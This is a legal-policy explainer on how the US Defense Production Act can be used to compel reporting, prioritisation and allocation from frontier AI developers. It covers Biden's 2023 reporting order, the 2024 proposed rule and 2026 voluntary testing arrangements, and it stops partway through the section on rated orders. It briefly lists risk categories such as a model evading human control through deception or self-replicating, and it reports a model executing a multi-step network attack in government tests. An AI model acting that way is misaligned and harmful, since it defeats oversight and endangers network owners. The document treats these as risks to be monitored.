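# The Defense Production Act and frontier AI developers: what the US government can order, and what it cannot

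## What the Defense Production Act is and whom it covers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a US law that lets the president direct and finance private industry for national defense. Officials use it mostly for military equipment and disaster supplies. Since 2023 they have also turned to it in dealing with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Act to require developers to report on their training activities and safety tests. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make one developer, Anthropic, supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

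### Seven titles, of which three survive

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. The Truman administration wanted to steer factories toward military production, and most of the powers that had let Roosevelt do so in the Second World War had lapsed after 1945. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a history from Congress's own research service, trace the new law to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The table of contents in Congress's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) still lists all seven original titles:

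- Title I: priorities and allocations
- Title II: requisition and condemnation of property (ended June 1953)
- Title III: expansion of productive capacity and supply
- Title IV: price and wage stabilization (ended April 1953)
- Title V: settlement of labor disputes (ended April 1953)
- Title VI: control of consumer and real estate credit (ended in stages, 1952 and 1953)
- Title VII: general provisions

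Truman could therefore cap the price of a metal, requisition a stock of it and force a settlement of some labor disputes. His successors kept the power to rank and allocate work, to pay for production and to ask questions. Congress repealed the four defunct titles in 2009, and section 104 now bars interpreting the Act to allow wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. Most of the surviving powers currently expire on December 11, 2026, the end date of a stopgap funding bill. In September, Edwards (2026) reported the House's passage of that bill in *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

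Title I holds the main power to compel. Section 101(a) lets the president require a company to accept a contract or purchase order, known as a rated order, and perform it ahead of its other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Ratings come in two grades. A company must put a "DO" order ahead of all unrated work, and a "DX" order ahead of a conflicting "DO" order. The Pentagon includes a rating in virtually every eligible contract, such as those for mine-resistant vehicles. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) puts the Pentagon's use of Title I at more than 300,000 times a year. Allocation is far rarer. The classic example is the Korean War program that divided aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers.

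Under Title III, the president can finance production by guaranteeing private loans, lending directly, buying or promising to buy what is produced, and in some cases subsidizing it. Before signing a purchase contract under section 303, the president must personally determine in writing that the item is essential to national defense, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the purchase is the most cost-effective way to meet the need. The president must also notify two congressional committees. If total spending on one shortfall would pass $50 million, the Act requires a 30-day wait and authorization by Congress. The president can waive all of these conditions during a national emergency, including one that the president has declared.

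The money comes mainly from a dedicated Treasury account, the DPA Fund. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. American and Canadian businesses can receive funding, as can British and Australian ones within limits. The government has lately favored energy projects. In April 2026, President Trump determined that natural gas transmission and storage were essential to national defense. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described a payment toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

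For AI, Baker proposed using Title III to build an American source of extreme ultraviolet lithography scanners, the machines that etch the finest chip circuits and that only one Dutch company makes. He also suggested guaranteed purchases of labeled data for military and intelligence models. A developer can turn the money down, so Title III gives officials very little leverage over an unwilling company.

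Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry clause and several separate powers. Section 705 lets the government obtain information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, and officials use it mainly to study the defense industrial base. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America carried the announcement of a survey that would ask about 500 manufacturing entities what holds back industrial 3D printing. The survey would be run by the Department of War (the Department of Defense in the statute and older documents) and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Baker noted in 2021 that the Bureau had published no such assessment of American AI since 1994. Section 708 lets companies make government-sponsored voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law.

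### What a training run needs

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Chips process a very large amount of data and gradually adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the model performs well. The largest runs need a cluster of many thousands of specialized chips, joined by fast networking so that they work as one machine, in a data center that can power and cool them for weeks or months. Some developers own their clusters and others rent from cloud providers. An official who wants to learn about a run, delay it or use its hardware may therefore be able to go to the chipmaker, the cloud provider or the developer.

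### How the definitions reach AI companies

The Act defines "person" to include individuals, corporations, any other organized group, and state and local governments. Under Title I, the president may direct an order to any person he finds capable of performing it, so a company can be covered without an existing defense contract. A rated order can bind an AI company, but it cannot make a particular engineer work there because Section 101 excludes employment contracts.

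The order must also serve "national defense", a term Congress has expanded well beyond the armed forces. It covers programs for military and energy production or construction, aid to other countries for their militaries or critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and activities directly related to these. It also covers emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief statute, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The 1950 definition referred to the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense. Congress added space in 1970. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress then added emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

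AI can fall under this definition in two ways. A model that the military uses for planning or intelligence can support a military program. An official worried about AI-assisted attacks on the power grid could instead cite critical infrastructure, which Congress defines to include "cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security. But the definition covers only "programs", and training a commercial chatbot is not in itself a national defense program, so the government has to name the program that its order would support.

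Of the three companies, the chip maker fits the Act's definitions most easily. The Act defines "materials" to include raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply, as well as technical information and services ancillary to their use. A chip is clearly a component and a product, and the software that makes it usable probably counts as ancillary. Baker suggested that the government might prioritize and allocate capacity for generic chips as companies turn to chips designed for a single product.

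A cloud provider falls most naturally under "facilities". The term covers buildings, structures and other improvements to real property, except farms, places of worship and private homes. It also covers services relating to the use of a building. A data center is a building, and renting out the machines inside it is at least arguably a service relating to its use. Baker treats priority access to cloud computing as an available use of Title I.

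With the model developer the argument takes more steps. "Services" means any effort needed for, or incidental to, one of several things:

- developing, producing, distributing or using an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item"
- building facilities
- moving people and property by civil transportation
- other national defense programs and activities

A critical technology is any technology the president designates as essential to national defense, and a critical technology item is a material that uses or derives from one. If the president designated frontier AI, a model could become a critical technology item, and training or running it would then count as a service.

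The word "material" is the weak point in this argument. Congress's list reads like an inventory of physical goods, and a developer could argue that a file of weights is none of them. The government could reasonably reply that developers sell access to models as commercial products, and that the last item in the definition of services, which Congress added in 2009, covers work that supports a national defense program even if it involves no material.

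A developer would probably lose an argument that the Act does not cover AI. Rozenshtein notes that agencies already use priority ratings for software and information technology services, and that Biden's use of the Act makes the objection harder to defend. Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, concludes that the Act "applies to the constellation of technologies known as AI", though its drafters had steel and tanks in mind. Neither takes this to mean that every demand would be lawful. A demand to deliver an existing model sooner is very different from a demand to build a model the company has never offered, even if both count as services.

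### Which department would act

Congress gave nearly all of these powers to the president, who has delegated most of them to cabinet secretaries. The governing document is the White House's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), signed by President Obama and still in force as amended. The law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls it the government's "operating manual" for the Act. The order divides the Title I powers by resource: Agriculture has food, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transportation, Defense has water, and Energy originally had all forms of energy. Commerce has "all other materials, services, and facilities". The 2012 order does not mention computing, so chips, cloud capacity and AI services all fall to Commerce, which acts through its Bureau of Industry and Security under regulations called the Defense Priorities and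 Allocations System.

Commerce cannot act on its own judgment. Under section 202 of the same order, a secretary may use Title I only for a program that the responsible secretary has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that finding for military programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security makes it for everything outside the military and energy fields. If an order were meant to protect civilian infrastructure from a dangerous AI model, Commerce would have the power over the computing, but Homeland Security would have to make the finding. For a military program, the Pentagon can do most of this itself because Commerce has already delegated to it the authority to place rated orders.

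Before a department controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, its secretary must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that defense needs cannot be met without significantly disrupting that market. The president must approve that finding.

President Trump amended the delegations twice in 2026, both times on energy. Executive Order 14391 of March 13, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), let the Energy Secretary act alongside Commerce under section 101(c), a separate power to maximize domestic energy supplies. On September 8, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) let the Interior Secretary share the energy powers with Energy and sent disputes between secretaries over energy to the National Energy Dominance Council. Commerce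 kept its authority over "all other" resources. The amendments affect AI mainly through electricity. Baker imagined the government using the Act to route power to server farms, and such an order would now probably come from Energy or Interior.

A developer would probably gain little by objecting that an order came from the wrong department. The president can exercise the powers directly or rewrite the delegation, and Obama's order ends with a standard clause providing that it creates no right a private party can enforce against the government.

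### Informing, prioritizing, allocating and requisitioning

The Act grants several powers, and legal arguments about it often go wrong by treating them as a single power to commandeer industry. If a developer had rented a large cluster for a three-month training run, the government could interfere in four ways, which differ in legal basis and severity.

| Power | Legal basis | What the government demands | Effect on the run |
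|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Section 705 (Title VII) | Answers, records or access | The run continues, and the developer reports on it |
| Prioritizing | Section 101(a)(1) (Title I) | Acceptance of an order, and its performance before other work | The run waits if the government's job needs the same chips |
| Allocating | Section 101(a)(2) (Title I) | Distribution or use of a resource as the government directs | The provider reserves part of the cluster for the uses the government names |
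| Requisitioning | Title II, lapsed in 1953 | Surrender of property in return for payment | The government takes the chips |

The priorities power applies only to orders for goods or services placed by the government, or by a contractor that needs supplies for government work. An official who only wants a computing cluster to stand idle has no order to prioritize, and would have to look to the allocation power instead.

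The allocation power is worded far more broadly. The president may allocate resources "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he deems necessary or appropriate. Past use does little to clarify how far that power extends. Neenan and Nicastro, relying on a 2019 Homeland Security report, write that no president has made an allocation since the end of the Cold War, but Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic as one. The closest thing to a standing program is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from 1951. Airlines commit aircraft that the military can use in a crisis and in return get preference for its peacetime business. A reserve of computing capacity could work the same way, but airlines join voluntarily, so the program is little guide to what the government could impose on a cloud provider that refused.

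Allocation also differs from requisition, at least formally. A requisition transfers the property itself, while under an allocation order the owner keeps the chips and continues to operate them. The difference becomes small if the government allocates an entire cluster to its own use for a year. The cloud provider could then argue that officials were using Title I to recover the requisition power that Congress let lapse in 1953.

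## Requiring developers to report on training runs

In October 2023 President Biden used the mildest of these powers, the power to obtain information, on the companies training the largest AI models. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster.

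### The duties in section 4.2

The duty on developers applied to any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. Biden's order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

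A covered company had to describe its ongoing and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections around it. It also had to disclose who owned and who held the model's weights, and how it guarded them. Finally, it had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and explain what it had done to meet its safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a part of Commerce, was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to submit the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

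- making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use
- finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them
- using software to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication

Reports on planned training runs matter most to an official who might later want to use another part of the Act, because a rated order or an allocation cannot affect a run that has already finished.

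Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained anything on it. A cloud provider would therefore report the cluster, and the customer renting it would report the training run.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules that would make American cloud providers report foreign customers' training runs. Biden based this requirement on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing declaration of emergency over malicious cyber activity. A court ruling against his use of the Defense Production Act would therefore not have affected those rules.

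### Thresholds and a worked example

Biden left the lasting thresholds to Commerce, which had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until Commerce set them, the following figures applied:

- for most models, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations
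- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, on machines in a single data center linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A cluster exactly at the threshold could perform 10^20 operations a second. It would contain about 100,000 chips if each could perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. At full theoretical speed, the cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real runs are slower because chips sometimes wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilization, the cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

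The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, and the same cluster would reach it in 17 minutes at full speed or 42 minutes at 40% utilization. A cluster a hundred times smaller would reach it in about three days at 40%. Cluster reports would therefore have missed many of the clusters that could train a covered biological model, and the government would have depended on developers to report those training runs.

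### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before Commerce's deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The bureau made little about the survey public. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written while the survey was the only measure in place, had to rely on Commerce's social media posts to establish that reporting had begun.

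In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule to turn this one-time survey into a permanent system by adding a section on AI to its existing regulations for industrial surveys. The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Its definition of "company" included universities and research centers. The rule apparently would not have covered a subsidiary formed under foreign law and training a model abroad, even if an American developer owned it.

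Developers would have had to email notifications by the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering activities planned for the following six months. For example, a developer planning in early April to start a large run in August would have had to report it by April 15. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. If the Bureau found an answer incomplete, the developer would have had 14 days to resubmit it. Developers would have had seven days to answer follow-up questions, though they could have asked for more time. A developer with nothing left to report would still have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

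The six-month forecast was essential to this design because a 29-day run could start and finish between two quarterly filings, or before the answers to the Bureau's questions were due. Even with the forecast, a developer that decided on a run in late April and began it in May could have waited until July 15 to report it, by which time the run might be over.

The questions had to cover the three subjects in Biden's order, but the Bureau did not limit itself to them. It added a catch-all for other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The Bureau also changed some of the technical tests:

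| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
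| Cluster location | A single data center | No such limit |

Sparsity is a technique that lets a chip skip calculations involving zeros. Manufacturers sometimes advertise the higher speeds it makes possible, so the Bureau's wording excluded those figures from the count. The Bureau also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Dropping the single-site condition meant that a developer could not avoid reporting a cluster by splitting it between two buildings. Raising the network-speed threshold narrowed the rule by excluding clusters with links of, say, 200 gigabits per second.

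A less visible change may have opened a new gap in the reporting requirement. Biden's test counted the operations used to train a model, while the Bureau's counted those used in a training run. If a developer spent 8 × 10^25 operations on initial training and another 4 × 10^25 on later reinforcement learning, the model would exceed Biden's threshold, but the developer could argue that neither run exceeded the Bureau's. The Bureau defined training to include both stages, but it never said that companies had to add up the operations from each.

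The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all of them together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The Bureau also noted that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, but developers can estimate it before a run begins, when they cannot yet test the model's capabilities.

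The Bureau accepted comments until October 11, 2024, but did not complete the rule before Biden left office. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not finalized in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025) later that month, made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

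The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not the legal power to do so, which comes from section 705 of the Act. Obama's 2012 order still delegates that power to Commerce, so the department could probably send developers another survey without a new executive order.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Act, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports, make people keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". He may use these powers only as he judges "necessary or appropriate" to "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power to obtain information includes gathering it for industry studies "assessing the capabilities of the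 United States industrial base" to support national defense.

Two conditions limit the power. The president must issue regulations ensuring that a competent official defines the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has "adequate and authoritative data" on the subject. The second condition could matter more now than in 2023 because leading developers already give their models to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for voluntary testing. A developer could argue that the government therefore has the test results it wants. That argument would be harder to make about the location of clusters or the size of future runs.

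Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be too small to matter much to a frontier developer, but the prison term could worry its executives. If a company defies a subpoena, the government can also ask a federal court to order compliance and punish any further refusal as contempt. Violations of Title I orders carry separate penalties.

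Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring an information request that lacks a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget, so a company that receives a survey should check for one. The Bureau planned to use the number it already had for its industrial surveys.

The law also bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that a company submits and asks to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The Bureau proposed to treat every AI report as confidential.

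This protection may not stop Commerce from sharing reports with other agencies. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph barring disclosure of certain price-control records "to another Federal agency", but it deleted that paragraph in 1992, and the current text has no similar wording. A developer should probably assume that defense and intelligence agencies could see its answers.

The power might outlast the rest of the Act. Section 705 extends it for two years after the Act lapses, but a note in the Code cites the general expiry clause for the termination of section 705 itself. This leaves open to dispute how much authority would survive a lapse.

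### The dispute over Biden's use of the Act

In the preamble to the proposed rule, the Bureau connected AI reports to national defense through the companies that supply the military. Makers of aircraft, tanks, radar and cybersecurity software already use AI models in their products. The Bureau reasoned that these companies will need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive, so the government has to know how many companies can build such models and whether to stimulate more development. It also considered safety and security relevant to defense, because the military cannot depend on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can disable.

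This reasoning fits the 2003 amendment well for clusters, training plans and the protection of weights. A list of large clusters measures industrial capacity much as a list of shipyards does. Tests of whether a model can help terrorists make a biological weapon are further from the usual subject of an industry study. The Bureau said officials needed the results to decide whether to invest in countermeasures and better safeguards. That is plausible, but it means the government is studying the harm the industry's products might do to the country as well as their use in its defense.

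Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the order's legality soon after Biden signed it. Some argued that the Act concerns production, not restriction, or that AI did not present a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI calls these arguments "legally dubious". A reporting requirement does not restrict what a company can build, and Section 705 does not require an emergency.

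The Institute was less comfortable with how the order fit the Act's history. Earlier surveys, such as a study of communications technology supply chains that the Bureau completed in February 2022, recorded an industry's condition at one moment, whereas Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis" and in peacetime. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush warned that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. But his remark has little legal weight, and Congress expressly authorized industry studies eleven years later. The open-ended reporting is the more serious departure from past practice. The statute mentions reports and record-keeping without a time limit, but it also requires a defined scope and purpose, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent inquiry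 that includes a catch-all question.

Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra accepts that section 705 gives the president broad discretion, but only for the "enforcement or administration" of the Act, whose purpose is to make sure that critical goods and services are available for national defense. In Mehra's view, Biden was instead trying to counter general social harms and gather material for future regulation. Mehra adds that AI was not in short supply, since the industry earned more than $214 billion in the year after the order.

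Part of this criticism is misdirected. The passages Mehra quotes about fraud, bias, lost jobs and the labeling of AI content come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, which applied to dozens of unrelated instructions. Section 4.2 has its own stated purpose, the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. Its list of tests covers weapons, hacking and self-replication, not bias. The point about supply is also weak, because officials don't have to find a shortage before they study an industry, and often conduct the study to find out whether there is one.

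Mehra's stronger argument is about whether the order is connected closely enough to the Act. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a case about government contracting, a federal appeals court looked for a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it, not just a possible benefit. On this reading, the government would have to show how each kind of information helps it secure something the military or critical infrastructure needs. Showing that the reports might help against foreign rivals would not be enough. Biden's order addressed the connection in only a phrase. The Bureau's preamble explained it much better, and a court would probably have focused mostly on that explanation.

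Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that Congress must clearly authorize any power of vast economic or political importance. Mehra suggests that compliance could be costly and delay products, and notes that state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024. AI is clearly politically important, but Mehra gives no figure for the cost of the reports, and 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 very large companies is a small burden. An order to stop or redirect training would be much more vulnerable under the doctrine.

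Mehra thinks a new reporting order could survive in court if it addressed specific foreign threats and tied its demands to concrete defense needs, partly because courts give presidents more room in foreign affairs. Mehra's examples of lawful mandates include requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter enemy cyberattacks. That would be a much heavier burden than reporting, so Mehra seems to disagree with Biden more about the reasons for an order than about how much it requires of companies.

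The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, written during Biden's presidency, criticizes the order on broader grounds. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, calls the order a "backdoor licensing regime" that violates developers' privacy and property rights. It also sees little connection between AI and national defense, and notes that no model had yet won a $5 million prize for matching a Math Olympiad gold medalist.

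The last argument is out of date. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model carried out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person about 20 hours. The licensing charge does not match the text of section 4.2, which gave nobody the power to approve or reject a model. The concern about property is stronger, because details of a training run are valuable trade secrets and a leak could damage a company even if the official responsible went to prison.

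Another objection, based on the Act's structure, is that Congress did not intend Title VII to be the basis for a program for governing frontier AI. Ball and Frazier (2026) make this argument in *Kicking the Tires*, where they describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the law. They are right that it plays a supporting role, but Congress authorized industrial surveys under it, and a survey of AI developers differs from other industrial surveys more in its subject than in its legal form.

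No court ruled on the order before Trump revoked it. Judging by the text, the government would probably have won on the requirements to report clusters, training plans and security, and it had a reasonable case for requiring red-team results. The proposed catch-all would have been the easiest part to challenge, especially if the Bureau had used it to ask about risks with no evident connection to defense.

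### Compelled speech

A developer could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X Corp. against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges concluded that the law probably forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. An AI developer might make the same objection if asked to describe its "safety objectives" or to identify which of its activities endanger national security.

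This argument is weak against most of the 2023 duties. The location of a cluster and the number of operations in a run are facts, and the company would report them to an agency in confidence, whereas California's reports were for publication. Taxpayers and regulated businesses routinely make confidential factual reports to agencies. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an appeals court rejected an investment manager's First Amendment objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

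The objection would become much stronger if officials published the answers or made companies adopt the government's own description of their models. A careful drafter would ask what tests a company ran, what the results were and what it changed afterward, and leave out questions that call for an opinion. The Institute for Law & AI discusses the First Amendment in connection with a hypothetical license for AI models under the Atomic Energy Act, which could prevent a developer from publishing a model at all. That is a far more serious restraint than a confidential report.

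### Testing and access before release

Until the official guidance appeared, Biden's order required companies to submit results only from tests they had already conducted, so a company that had run none had no results to submit. The wording for the period after the guidance is less clear. It called for a model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing", and Commerce might have read that as assuming that every developer would test. The order is sometimes described as a testing requirement. Ball and Frazier, for instance, write that Biden used the Act "to require AI model testing".

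Whether officials could use section 705 to order a developer to run a particular test and report the result depends on the test. The government could point out that companies often have to produce new figures to answer a survey, and argue that running a standard set of questions through a model is not very different. The developer would reply that Congress authorized officials to collect information, not to commission experiments. The developer's argument gets stronger as the test takes more time and money. An automated test that takes an afternoon looks like part of a survey answer, while a months-long laboratory study of biological risks does not.

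If officials wanted instead to test the model themselves, they would rely on the power to inspect "premises or property". They could argue that an inspector may examine a machine, and that the only useful way to examine a model is to prompt it and study what it does. A court could accept this if the government was considering the model for a particular defense program. Ball and Frazier argue that the president would struggle to find a basis for vetting a model with little direct connection to a specific defense effort, and that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

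A demand for a copy of the weights would be even harder to defend. Congress authorized the inspection of property, which normally means that the owner keeps it. Weights are also the most valuable thing many developers own, and anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely. The inspection power seems better suited to checking reports about hardware. An official could visit a data center, count the chips and compare the total with the owner's report.

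None of these versions would let the government hold back a release, because Section 705 contains no power to delay, forbid or set conditions on anything. A developer could report a planned run of 10^27 operations, answer every question on time and begin training the next day, even if its answers alarmed officials. If it refused to answer, the government could prosecute it or ask a court to make it comply, but the refusal would not make the training itself illegal. To stop the run, officials would need some other authority, and the report would mainly help them know when and where to use it.

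### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

The Trump administration returned to pre-release testing in 2026, after Mythos raised fears about AI-assisted hacking. In May, when the administration was considering a government review system, Ball and Frazier proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks to test each significantly more capable model before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could use an existing emergency fund to help governments and businesses prepare.

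Trump chose a voluntary system the following month. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on June 2, does not invoke the Defense Production Act. It gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier outline asked for 90 days, and the administration abandoned a previous version after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One (2026).

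The June system selects models by what they can do, whereas Biden's selected them by how much computing went into them. Officials therefore learn more about finished or nearly finished models but much less about what is coming, because developers need not disclose planned training runs or new computing clusters. The June system also concentrates on cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology might never qualify.

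Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, permit or preclearance, so an agency cannot cite the section as its source of power to require one. This is weaker than the ban on licensing or preclearance requirements that Defense One reported. The order also preserves agencies' authority under other laws, which would include section 705.

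Trump signed another AI order on September 29, which makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). That day's safety commitments are in a separate one-page accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

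Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to possible future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". A company that broke its promises under the accord would not face the fines, prison terms or contempt proceedings available under section 705.

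The Bureau still uses its compulsory power to survey other industries. Its survey of industrial 3D printing rests on the same kind of authority as the AI survey of January 2024. If the administration decided that it was not learning enough through voluntary access, it could send AI developers a similar questionnaire while the Act remains in force. The safest version would cover clusters, planned training runs and security, and would include the names of the defense programs that depend on the answers.

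## Putting government work ahead of a developer's own

To get computing for a defense project ahead of other customers, officials would place a rated order under the priority power in section 101(a)(1), found in the U.S. Code under *Priority in contracts and orders*. Learning from a survey that a developer has booked a large cluster for August does not give them a claim on the cluster.

In 2009 Congress told each agency with this power to issue rules for using it. Commerce's rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, are part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The acceptance rules appear here as they stood in May 2025. Commerce changed part 700 in July 2026, so a drafter will need to check their current wording.

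### Who can place an order, and what it must contain

Commerce has authorized four agencies to place rated orders: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. They can also place orders for other agencies. Baker cites a government report listing the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center among the programs that have benefited.

A company may place a rated order only if it has received one itself or has official permission. A developer therefore cannot put a rating on its own chip purchases just because it considers its work vital to national security.

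Every rated order needs four elements:

- a rating and a symbol for the program it supports, such as DO-A7 for defense electronics and communications equipment
- a specific delivery date or dates
- the signature of an authorized person, which certifies that the order follows the rules
- a statement that this is a rated order for national defense and that the recipient must comply with the regulation

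The words "immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as a delivery date. This matters for cloud computing, which customers often buy as needed under a general agreement. If the agreement has no delivery dates, each later purchase order must include one, and the order's rating takes effect only when the supplier receives the order. For example, if the Pentagon signed an open-ended cloud contract in January, it could not claim in June that the contract had given its work priority for the past five months.

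The program symbol must refer to an approved program. If no approved program fits, officials must first request the required written finding from the Pentagon for military programs, or from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for homeland security and critical infrastructure. Baker writes that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve any order with the higher DX rating. In 2003 the Pentagon used a DX rating to speed up the supply of GPS receivers to British forces in Iraq.

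### Accepting or rejecting an order

A company must accept a rated order unless one of the regulation's exceptions applies. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and must explain any refusal in writing.

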